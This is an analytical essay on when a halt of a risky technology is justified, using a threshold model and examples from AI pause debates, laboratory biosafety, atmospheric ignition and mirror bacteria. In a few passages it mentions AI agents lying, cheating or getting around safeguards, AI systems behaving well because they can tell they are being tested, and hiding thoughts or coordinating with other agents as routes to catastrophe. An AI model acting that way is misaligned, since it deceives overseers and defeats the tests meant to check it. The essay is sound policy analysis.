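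In one of Gan's schedules, the company does safety research first and then develops its models at the original pace. Even if the safety research is somewhat weaker than Gan's main assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures, including the 75%, depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they mostly illustrate how much a pause could achieve if those judgements are right. They also show why f is not a fixed number, since a halt improves the controls if people use it for productive research and otherwise only postpones the danger.

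Hanson expects people to learn more from real systems than from waiting. The engineer who blogs as prof serious agrees in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), and worries that rules against speculative harms obstruct the experiments needed to understand a risk. He would rather invest in spotting harm early and reacting fast. That works if the first harms are small enough to react to. A halt on large systems could still let researchers experiment on small ones, though these may not behave the same way.

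### Lives lost by waiting

H includes whatever the technology would have given people, which for AI might be many more years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

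Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If building it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

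That figure is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also treats years of life as interchangeable, so a gamble with a 96% chance that everyone dies now comes out better than a guaranteed 40 more years each. Few people would accept that gamble on behalf of their children. Bostrom counts only people already alive, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

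Almost nobody proposes a choice between launching now and never launching, so his calculations about timing are more useful. In these, launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, and waiting is better as the risk rises, typically for less than ten years. The longest delays are best when safety progresses at an intermediate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. The best plan is often to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before using it fully.

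Matthew Barnett made a rougher version of the same comparison in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024). He noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. For someone who cares mostly about people alive now, a one-year pause would therefore be justified only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. This overstates how many deaths the pause would cause, because it assumes that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived.

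Kokotajlo accepted the 0.7% and thought a one-year pause right around the arrival of artificial general intelligence would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted it, since he put the entire risk at not much more than 10%. In the model, H is 0.7% of L. With p at 0.1 and s at 0.9, a pause that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile if controls had more than an 8% chance of failing, while one that removed only a tenth of the danger would be worthwhile only if that chance were more than 78%. Barnett and Kokotajlo could settle most of their disagreement by finding out what a year of safety work achieves.

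### Who has to supply the evidence?

Suppose controls either work completely or fail completely, and nobody knows which. Then f is how confident people should be that they fail, and the threshold becomes a standard of proof. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, which corresponds to 0.5. That would be too strict for the original example, where 0.22 is enough, and would be right only if the loss from halting were 45 instead of 20. The standard should be lower when a mistaken halt does less harm than a mistaken decision to continue.

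The *precautionary principle* is the best-known argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, though only its stronger versions go that far. The Rio Declaration only lowers the proof that governments need before they act. The United Nations World Charter for Nature had gone further in 1982, stating that activities should not proceed when their potential harm is not fully understood. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which explicitly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

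The law professor Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks, and so does the lack of it, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. In the asbestos case, for example, a ban might have caused more car crashes because of the replacement brakes. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losing what they have more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as safe. He accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money to prevent it. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he recommends weighing costs against benefits instead of following the principle.

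The threshold model does what Sunstein recommends, since H can include the dangers that a halt creates. But his objection is much weaker against a rule that makes one party answer one question. American law requires drug companies to show that their drugs are safe, and this doesn't paralyse anybody, since regulators approve dozens of new drugs a year. The rule still does harm, because some patients die while they wait for a drug that turns out to work.

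Sunstein's objection is also weaker when only one of the dangers is irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on irreversibility to argue that the precautionary principle obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. It bases this duty partly on the right to life. Lawyers disagree about how binding the principle is, and a government could fulfil a duty to reduce the risk without a halt if ordinary controls were good enough.

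Drug licensing shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where the law already required it to submit evidence of safety. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, without having to prove that the drug was harmful. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors elsewhere had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then also required companies to show that new drugs work. Companies can still experiment under this burden, because regulators let them test a drug on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands.

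Nuclear regulators have fewer past disasters to learn from. An applicant for an American reactor licence must provide reasonable assurance, but not certainty, that the plant will adequately protect the public. Because severe accidents are rare, engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply will fail, then combine the results to estimate the chance that the reactor core melts. In effect, they are estimating f for a catastrophe that the plant has never had. A neighbour who opposes the licence must raise a specific objection with some support, which the applicant then has to answer.

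That division of labour would suit arguments about catastrophe scenarios. An advocate of a halt would have to describe a credible pathway to catastrophe rather than a vague fear, and the developer would then have to show that controls block it well enough. Developers usually know far more about their own safeguards than outsiders do, so it is reasonable to ask them for the evidence. They may also be too willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

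Workplace safety rules also expect the person who creates a hazard to explain the choice of controls. The NIOSH ranking puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as ventilation, changes to how people work, and protective equipment. Elimination comes first because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to wear a mask. The ranking starts with the most effective measure, whereas the asbestos court wanted the EPA to start with the least burdensome one and work up to a ban. The ranking leaves out cost, so an employer may move down it when a higher level isn't feasible.

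Putting the burden on AI developers could cause harms that putting it on drug companies doesn't. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power unsustainably, because companies that can afford to prove their models safe would control a technology that everyone else needs. If that is likely, the resulting harm belongs in H and could be a large part of it.

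### Is overregulation a small mistake?

Grace's claim that overregulating AI would do minuscule harm next to underregulating it means that H is tiny compared with L. The threshold would then be close to zero unless p or s were tiny too. Grace adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, so she counts them as the same small mistake as overregulation. The deaths from delay that Bostrom points to are a serious harm, but they don't refute her claim for short halts. A year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.7% of the people alive, and a modest reduction in a 10% risk of extinction would outweigh that.

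The best reply is that regulation could itself cause a catastrophe. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that the rules some very worried people want have a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of handing control to governments that are worse than companies at making AI safe. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a similar case through very short stories about rules that backfire.

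Let r be the added chance that a halt causes a loss as bad as L. The expected loss from halting becomes H + r × L, and the threshold becomes (H + r × L) / (p × s × L). In the original example, an r of 1% raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.33. An r of 5% raises it to 0.78, and at 7% no halt is worthwhile. Making L larger no longer brings the threshold down to zero, because L now appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With r at 1%, the threshold never falls below 0.11, however bad extinction would be.

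Grace's argument therefore works only if r is small as well as H. Ngo gave no figure for r and said he was not sure how high it was. Kokotajlo replied that surgery often goes badly too, and that doctors still operate on patients who would probably die without it. He opposed a general increase in AI regulation and preferred specific measures, such as making companies report what their systems can do. He also thought companies would find it harder to bend a simple pause to their own interests than a complicated set of rules, which is a reason to expect a lower r from a halt than from some milder alternatives.

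A halt that never ended would make H much larger. Grace thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, and compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Hanson's example of nuclear power suggests that rules can outlast their usefulness by decades. But nuclear power had coal and gas as substitutes, and if AI could cure most diseases, the pressure to restart it would be far stronger.

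## What evidence would show that ordinary controls are inadequate?

An estimate of f, the chance that ordinary controls fail, needs evidence. Some features of a danger, or of the controls against it, make failure more likely, and people can look for them before a catastrophe happens.

| Reason to expect controls to fall short | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
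| Harm spreads faster than people can respond | Responders find the first cases only after several rounds of spread | Responders have repeatedly contained similar outbreaks |
| One failure is enough and cannot be undone | The harm copies itself, and nothing known would stop it | Earlier releases died out, or left people able to repair the damage |
| Attack is lastingly easier than defence | Attackers keep their advantage after years of heavy spending on defence | Blocking an attack becomes cheaper than mounting one |
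| The control relies on understanding that nobody has | Engineers cannot say when it will stop working | Engineers correctly predict how it behaves in new conditions |
| The control shares the weakness it guards against | One fault disables both the system and its safeguard | Safeguards of a different design keep working when the system fails |
| Those who must adopt it have reasons not to | A cheap, effective measure goes unused | Most organisations adopt it, willingly or under inspection |
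| Nobody can tell whether it is working | The records would look the same if it had failed | Testers plant failures and the operators find them |

Irreversibility makes the loss from a failure larger, so people can tolerate fewer failures. Unlike the other kinds of evidence, it doesn't show how often controls fail. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, would be a serious case if nothing in nature could limit their spread.

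Speed matters because a spreading danger grows before anyone notices it. An outbreak that doubles every three days will be 128 times as large if officials take three weeks to find it. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing virology institute caught SARS, a severe lung infection, at work. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, record that the first case anyone identified was one researcher's mother, who died, so the virus had already left the laboratory by then. Officials still stopped the outbreak after a handful of cases, partly because people with SARS seldom infect others before they feel ill. The same response would have been much less likely to stop Covid-19, which people often spread before they feel ill.

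New forms of attack often have the advantage for a while, as hackers did in the early years of the internet, so a temporary lead is weak evidence that ordinary controls are inadequate. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed a better test for missile defence in 1985. Adding to the defence had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Attackers will eventually overcome a defence that fails this test, however well it works at first.

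A control can work for a long time without anyone understanding why. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, more than a century before chemists isolated vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy struck its Arctic expedition of 1875. Nobody had known which property of the lemon mattered, so they couldn't tell that the switch was dangerous. The same worry applies to any safeguard that engineers developed by trial and error and now want to use on something much more powerful.

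A safeguard can share the weakness of the system it protects, as Maersk's backup machines did when NotPetya struck. In laboratories, the shared weakness can be human error. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, in which procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%. Adding another procedure is a poor remedy because the same staff would have to follow it, whereas a door that stays locked until decontamination has finished does not rely on their memory.

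### A control that laboratories do without

Few laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens routinely test their workers for infection. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated the effects of such testing. Their model had 20 laboratory workers and 980 people in the surrounding community, and each run began with one worker catching a virus like early Covid-19. Without routine testing, the virus infected at least 50 people within 100 days in 42% of runs. Testing the workers once a week lowered this to 20% if the tests were fairly accurate and infected workers isolated after a day, or 30% if the tests were poor and isolation took two days. Each further day of delay raised the odds of an outbreak by about 15%.

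Researchers at these laboratories suggested why managers don't test staff. Managers may think existing precautions are enough, or worry about the expense and false alarms. Risk assessments also tend to focus on staff rather than society. A laboratory would pay for the tests, while most of the benefit would go to people outside it. This is good evidence that managers are reluctant to adopt controls. However, Boston University screened staff at its high-containment laboratories during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the practical difficulties are manageable, and a law or a condition on research grants might be enough to overcome the reluctance.

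People also have reasons to hide failures. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers who report an accident risk blame, their laboratories risk losing money, and governments risk embarrassment. They collected 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016, including a few deliberate attacks, and consider the total a large underestimate. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. If most failures go unrecorded, a short list of accidents could mean either that the controls work well or that people don't report when they fail.

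### A pathway that physics closed

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, a fellow physicist on the project, dismissed the idea at once. But according to the writer Pearl Buck, the proposed pathway alone worried Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the project, enough that he told Robert Oppenheimer work should stop if there were even the slightest chance of such a fire.

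Physicists had ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by the first bomb test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would end all life on Earth, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 1946, Teller and his colleagues at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, wrote up a fuller calculation. They compared how fast reactions between nitrogen nuclei add energy to hot air with how fast the air's electrons lose energy by radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reactions can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

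The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains.

No bomb could have come close to heating a large enough volume of air to that temperature. A self-sustaining reaction would have required heating a ball of air roughly 60 metres in radius. That would have taken all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The physicists also thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

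In the threshold model, the calculation reduced p, the chance that an open pathway leads to catastrophe, to almost zero, so it did not matter whether anyone had a control for a burning atmosphere.

Even so, the physicists allowed a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Their caution was sensible, since a calculation can fail by leaving out a reaction. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The atmospheric calculation was safer than most because it combined pessimistic assumptions with a margin.

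### How often laboratories leak

High-containment laboratories use sealed rooms, filtered air and protective clothing to keep dangerous microbes in. They have decades of records, so analysts can estimate how often these controls fail.

Cohen and colleagues report an estimate by the researcher Lynn Klotz, who studied 14 laboratories working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. From accidents between 2003 and 2017, Klotz put the chance of a release at 0.3% per laboratory per year. Over five years, he calculated, the 14 laboratories together had a 15.8% chance of releasing a virus into the community and about a 2.5% chance of starting a pandemic. (Compounding 0.3% over 70 laboratory-years gives 19%, so the published figures do not match exactly.)

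The official American record looks much better. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, counted 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. It says that since 2003 this work has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illnesses among the public. Laboratories sent the program 215 reports of releases in 2023, but "releases" includes exposures of staff inside the building. One worker fell ill and infected nobody else. Between 2004 and 2010 there were 639 such reports, of which 11 involved infections and none led to a death or further spread, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

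This record is reassuring about the regulated laboratories, but it omits accidents that the regulations don't cover. Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain. His death is not in the count because the regulations exempted that strain. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research.

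The good record also depends on which microbes got out. Many of the pathogens on the American list, such as anthrax, rarely pass from person to person. If all 11 infections had been with a virus like early Covid-19, the 42% rate in the simulation by Cohen and colleagues would imply four or five outbreaks of at least 50 people.

Canada can better measure how often exposures happen because its law requires laboratories to report them. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 licences, with two suspected infections. Exposures are only early steps towards an epidemic, but counting them shows whether those steps are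 becoming more or less common.

Even with good records, experts can disagree about the risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, describes two estimates based on the same data. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who study epidemics and health security, put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such experiments, factored in his own laboratory's special precautions and put the figure at once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Records of infected workers could not establish how much those precautions reduced the risk, and Fouchier had a stake in the answer.

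Klotz's figures suggest that containment good enough for anthrax may be inadequate for a contagious flu virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that a pandemic caused by research on such a virus would kill at least two million people. If five years of work by 14 laboratories has a 2.5% chance of causing one, the expected toll is at least 50,000 deaths, and the research would have to save more lives than that to be justified.

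The same figures do not show that every ordinary control would be inadequate. If testing workers once a week reduced the risk of a pandemic as much as it reduced outbreaks in the simulation, the average would fall to between about 24,000 and 36,000 deaths. Testing them five times a week would, on the optimistic assumptions, lower it to about 14,000. Someone who wants to halt the research should compare a halt with continuing under these stricter controls, as the asbestos court required of the EPA. An average of 14,000 deaths might well justify stopping the most dangerous experiments, but the case for doing so is much weaker than it would be at 50,000.

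### Which evidence is strongest?

Evidence about whether controls will fail varies a great deal in how much it can settle. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. **Impossibility results.** A proof that no control of some kind can work settles the matter for that kind, but often only for a perfect control. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without false alarms, and people still find antivirus software useful.
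2. **Physical calculations.** These can rule out a pathway, as at Los Alamos, or show that a control is too weak. They are most convincing when the laws are well known and the assumptions err towards danger.
3. **Failure rates of similar controls.** These include whatever goes wrong in practice, such as human error, provided that people report it and that the new danger is similar enough to the old ones.
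4. **Realistic tests.** In 2015, undercover American officials got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. A failure like that is hard to explain away. A pass means less, since real attackers may try something that the testers did not.
5. **Near misses.** A near miss proves that part of a control can fail. It also proves that something else stopped the harm, which may have been another safeguard or just luck.
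6. **Expert judgment.** Experts can consider a danger as a whole before anything has gone wrong, but they can also disagree by a factor of millions.

Good evidence of a lower-ranked type can be worth more than poor evidence of a higher-ranked type. For instance, a realistic test of the actual safeguard is better evidence than the failure rate of a control that only loosely resembles it.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After n years without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance of a pandemic is below one in 10,000 per laboratory per year would therefore take about 30,000 laboratory-years without one. Three thousand similar laboratories could accumulate that record in a decade, but the 14 that Klotz studied would need more than 2,000 years. A new and rare technology is therefore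 unlikely to have a long enough record when people are deciding whether to halt it.

For such a technology, most of the available evidence may be expert judgment. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with a prominent AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do much better, unless a superintelligence able to defeat one could defeat the others for the same reason. So even a clear judgment by a well-informed expert leaves a wide range of possible values for f.

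### When proof would be the catastrophe

Evidence that controls will fail is useful only if it arrives in time for a halt. If governments need two years to agree on a halt and put it into effect, conclusive evidence that appears one year before the catastrophe is too late. A sceptic who accepts only the catastrophe itself as evidence makes the inadequacy requirement impossible to meet in time, and so rules out halting the most dangerous technologies.

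Irving (2026) made this argument about AI in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for TIME. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He says the number is a rough one that reflects how many basic disputes about AI's future and safety remain open. He does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

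The argument about timing is stronger than the argument for even odds. Developers can only test the systems they have, and Irving expects a crucial change once AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. A safeguard could therefore pass every test before that point and still fail afterwards. Open disputes alone do not make the odds even. Scientists have often disagreed about whether a food additive causes cancer, but their disagreement did not justify putting the chance at 50%.

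According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving also names four skills that an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He considers them close to what companies already train their models to do. If he is right, the pathway is more plausible, but that does not show how likely the safeguards are to fail.

His conclusion does not require even odds, since a residual risk of 5% would still exceed the 2.2% threshold in the earlier, invented example.

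In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, gives another reason why proof may come late. Cotra compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence so that people who start with different opinions can agree on the rest. This makes science slow. For example, Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that norms this cautious will get us killed by AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

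Her example is a randomised trial by the evaluator METR, which found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. That result was out of date within months. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from later that year, the method no longer worked, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to work without AI.

### Warnings that nothing could disprove

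If "we will only know when it is too late" were enough to justify a halt, people could halt almost anything. In 2008 critics went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and proof of that danger would have come too late to prevent it.

Cotra takes this worry seriously, although she fears AI much more than most people do. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines and adopt other destructive policies than to regulate AI carefully. Her example of Arrhenius needs the same caution, because people remember him for being right and have forgotten most of the speculative warnings that came to nothing.

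A warning is falsifiable if something people could observe beforehand would count against it, even if proof that it was right would come too late. The catastrophe feared from the collider had no precedent, but the theory behind it had consequences that astronomers could check. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Some critics objected that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, whereas slow ones from the collider might stay. Physicists then pointed to very dense stars, which would have stopped even the fast black holes and have also survived.

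It is fair to ask advocates of a halt what we would expect to see in the next year or two if the controls were going to fail, and how that would differ if they were going to work. An advocate who cannot answer has given sceptics little reason to change their minds. Sceptics who demand proof should likewise have to say which result, short of disaster, would be enough.

### Evidence that could arrive in time

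Partial evidence can justify a halt when the threshold for halting is well below certainty. Suppose people initially give controls a 10% chance of failing, and a halt is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 22%. They agree on a test that would give a bad result 80% of the time if the controls are going to fail and 20% of the time if they are going to work. A bad result raises the chance of failure to about 31%, which justifies a halt. A good result lowers it to about 3%, which does not. Neither result is close to proof, but either could come before the catastrophe, and the result could count against the view of whoever proposed the test.

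Laboratories already produce evidence about whether ordinary controls are adequate. In a pandemic that started in a laboratory, a worker would be exposed to a pathogen, become infected and pass it to other people. The early steps happen often enough to count. If exposures became more common or laboratories took longer to notice them, there would be reason to doubt containment before a pathogen escaped. The case for a halt would weaken if infections stayed rare under mandatory reporting and outside inspection.

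For a technology with no such record, engineers could test a safeguard on weaker versions and record their predictions of how it will perform on stronger ones. A safeguard that gets worse with each generation is a warning even while it still works. If it keeps improving, or performs as they predicted, that counts against a halt. Testers can also plant failures to see whether operators notice them. To judge whether organisations will adopt a control, people can check how many adopted the last one they promised and how long they took.

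Cotra thinks evidence like this could still produce a consensus about AI in time. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. People have since done all three, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to finish a task. She hopes for enough agreement to support serious technical standards, which would be ordinary controls. A halt would probably need more evidence, or a lower threshold for halting.

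The people who run the tests should decide beforehand what each result would mean, since both sides will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome one. The tests also need to be hard to cheat. If an AI system behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, or a laboratory conceals its accidents, a bad result might appear only 30% of the time when the controls are going to fail. In the same example, a bad result would raise the chance of failure from 10% to only 14%, and a good one would lower it to 9%. Both are below the 22% threshold, so the test could no longer justify a halt.

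## Is the case against mirror bacteria strong enough?

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so there are no escapes to count or strain to test. Even so, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They made a much fuller attempt than Joy to show in advance that ordinary controls would fail, giving a reason to doubt each one. The details are in an accompanying technical report, which has 24 authors and 299 pages, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*.

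Several of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells that researchers could "safely deploy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who signed the article, said in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that the group had hoped to find a fatal flaw in its reasoning but could not after several years. That hope is reassuring about their motives, but failing to disprove a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating one. Another signatory, the biochemist Michael Kay, said they lacked the information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

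### Left hands and right hands

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you cannot rotate one to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things nearly always use the same form of each molecule, building their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. The opposite forms would apparently have worked just as well. In *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain that mirror DNA would store information as effectively as ours, though its helix would turn the other way.

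A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution cannot turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because it works in small steps and a cell with only some of its machinery reversed would not function. Engineers might make one by assembling mirror versions of all its parts, or by converting an ordinary cell piece by piece. Chemists can already make mirror DNA more than a thousand letters long and some large mirror proteins. They have not made a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, and nobody has yet assembled a living cell, mirror or ordinary, from non-living parts. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the American research organisation RAND, says that scientists might succeed in 10 to 30 years.

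Early enthusiasts thought mirror life would be safe because it would hardly interact with other life. The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it could be used for experiments isolated from other life, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. Church later signed the *Science* article, which treats this limited interaction as the source of the danger.

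Our immune system detects bacteria with receptors that fit the shapes of particular bacterial molecules. Some immune cells then swallow the bacteria, cut up their proteins and show the pieces to other cells, which organise the rest of the response. Mirror molecules would probably fit the receptors badly, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely result with two inherited disorders that each disable one part of this process. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment.

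Mirror bacteria would also escape many of the natural enemies that limit populations of ordinary bacteria. Phages, the viruses that kill more bacteria than anything else does, could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow a mirror bacterium but would struggle to digest it.

Most of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium too, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on as little as 20 millionths of a gram of suitable food per litre, and soil, fresh water and animal tissue often contain that much. Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary ones, but a population grows whenever births exceed deaths. If an ordinary population had equal birth and death rates, a mirror version that reproduced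 at a fifth of the normal rate would still spread if it died at a sixth of the normal rate.

### Keeping them in

High-security laboratories are the most obvious ordinary control, and the evidence that they sometimes fail is the firmest in the case against mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues rely on the general record of accidents, while Cooper and Sweere rely on the 71 incidents that Manheim and Lewis collected. Klotz estimates that a bird flu laboratory has a 0.3% chance of a release each year. If ten laboratories worked on mirror bacteria for thirty years and leaked at that rate, the chance of at least one release would be about 59%.

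A release would not necessarily start an invasion. Cooper and Sweere expect the first mirror microbes to be fragile and to survive only in carefully prepared conditions. They add that making the microbes hardier would be far easier than creating them, and anyone who wanted to use them in industry would have a reason to do so.

Scientists could also make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient found only in the laboratory, so any that escaped would starve. Adamala and colleagues object that the bacteria might evolve out of this dependence, or that someone might make a mistake. Building in several dependencies would make escape less likely but could not rule it out. By 2026 Cooper, who had signed the *Science* article, was more positive. He and Sweere write that several dependencies could be robust against accidents, and they cite an experiment in which ordinary bacteria kept such a dependence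 through continuous evolution.

If this safeguard failed in only 1% of releases, the chance of a dangerous release from the ten laboratories would drop from 59% to about 0.9% over the thirty years. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how much the case depends on whether the safeguard works. If accidents were the only worry, some people might accept a risk of about 0.9% for a technology with large benefits.

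Deliberate misuse is harder to control. Adamala and colleagues think that someone who obtained a mirror bacterium could remove its dependence on the artificial nutrient comparatively easily. Others could follow the published methods to build a strain that never had the safeguard. The first laboratory's careful work would then increase the danger, because it would have solved the hardest problems for them.

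The claim that people could undo the safeguard is well founded, because doing so is ordinary genetic engineering, but we can only guess how likely anyone is to do it. Mirror bacteria would be a poor weapon for an army that wanted its own country to survive. However, a second RAND publication, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), points out that people might make mirror life because they want a weapon, reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. If scientists disagree about the danger, those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who think it is small.

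### Treating the sick

Doctors would probably have some drugs that worked. Cooper and Sweere expect two families of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones and the sulphonamides, to remain potent because they do not depend on handedness in the usual way. Researchers can test a drug without making a mirror bacterium by testing the drug's mirror image on an ordinary bacterium, which should give the same result. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports laboratory experiments on several approaches and concludes that many existing antibiotics are unlikely to work. Mirror versions of these antibiotics could be a starting point for new drugs.

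But antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system to clear an infection. People with severely weakened immune systems can die of an infection even when they take a potent drug, and Cooper and Sweere fear that everyone infected with mirror bacteria would be in that position. The surviving bacteria could then become resistant. This argument is based on other diseases, and how well it applies depends on how much of the immune system would still function.

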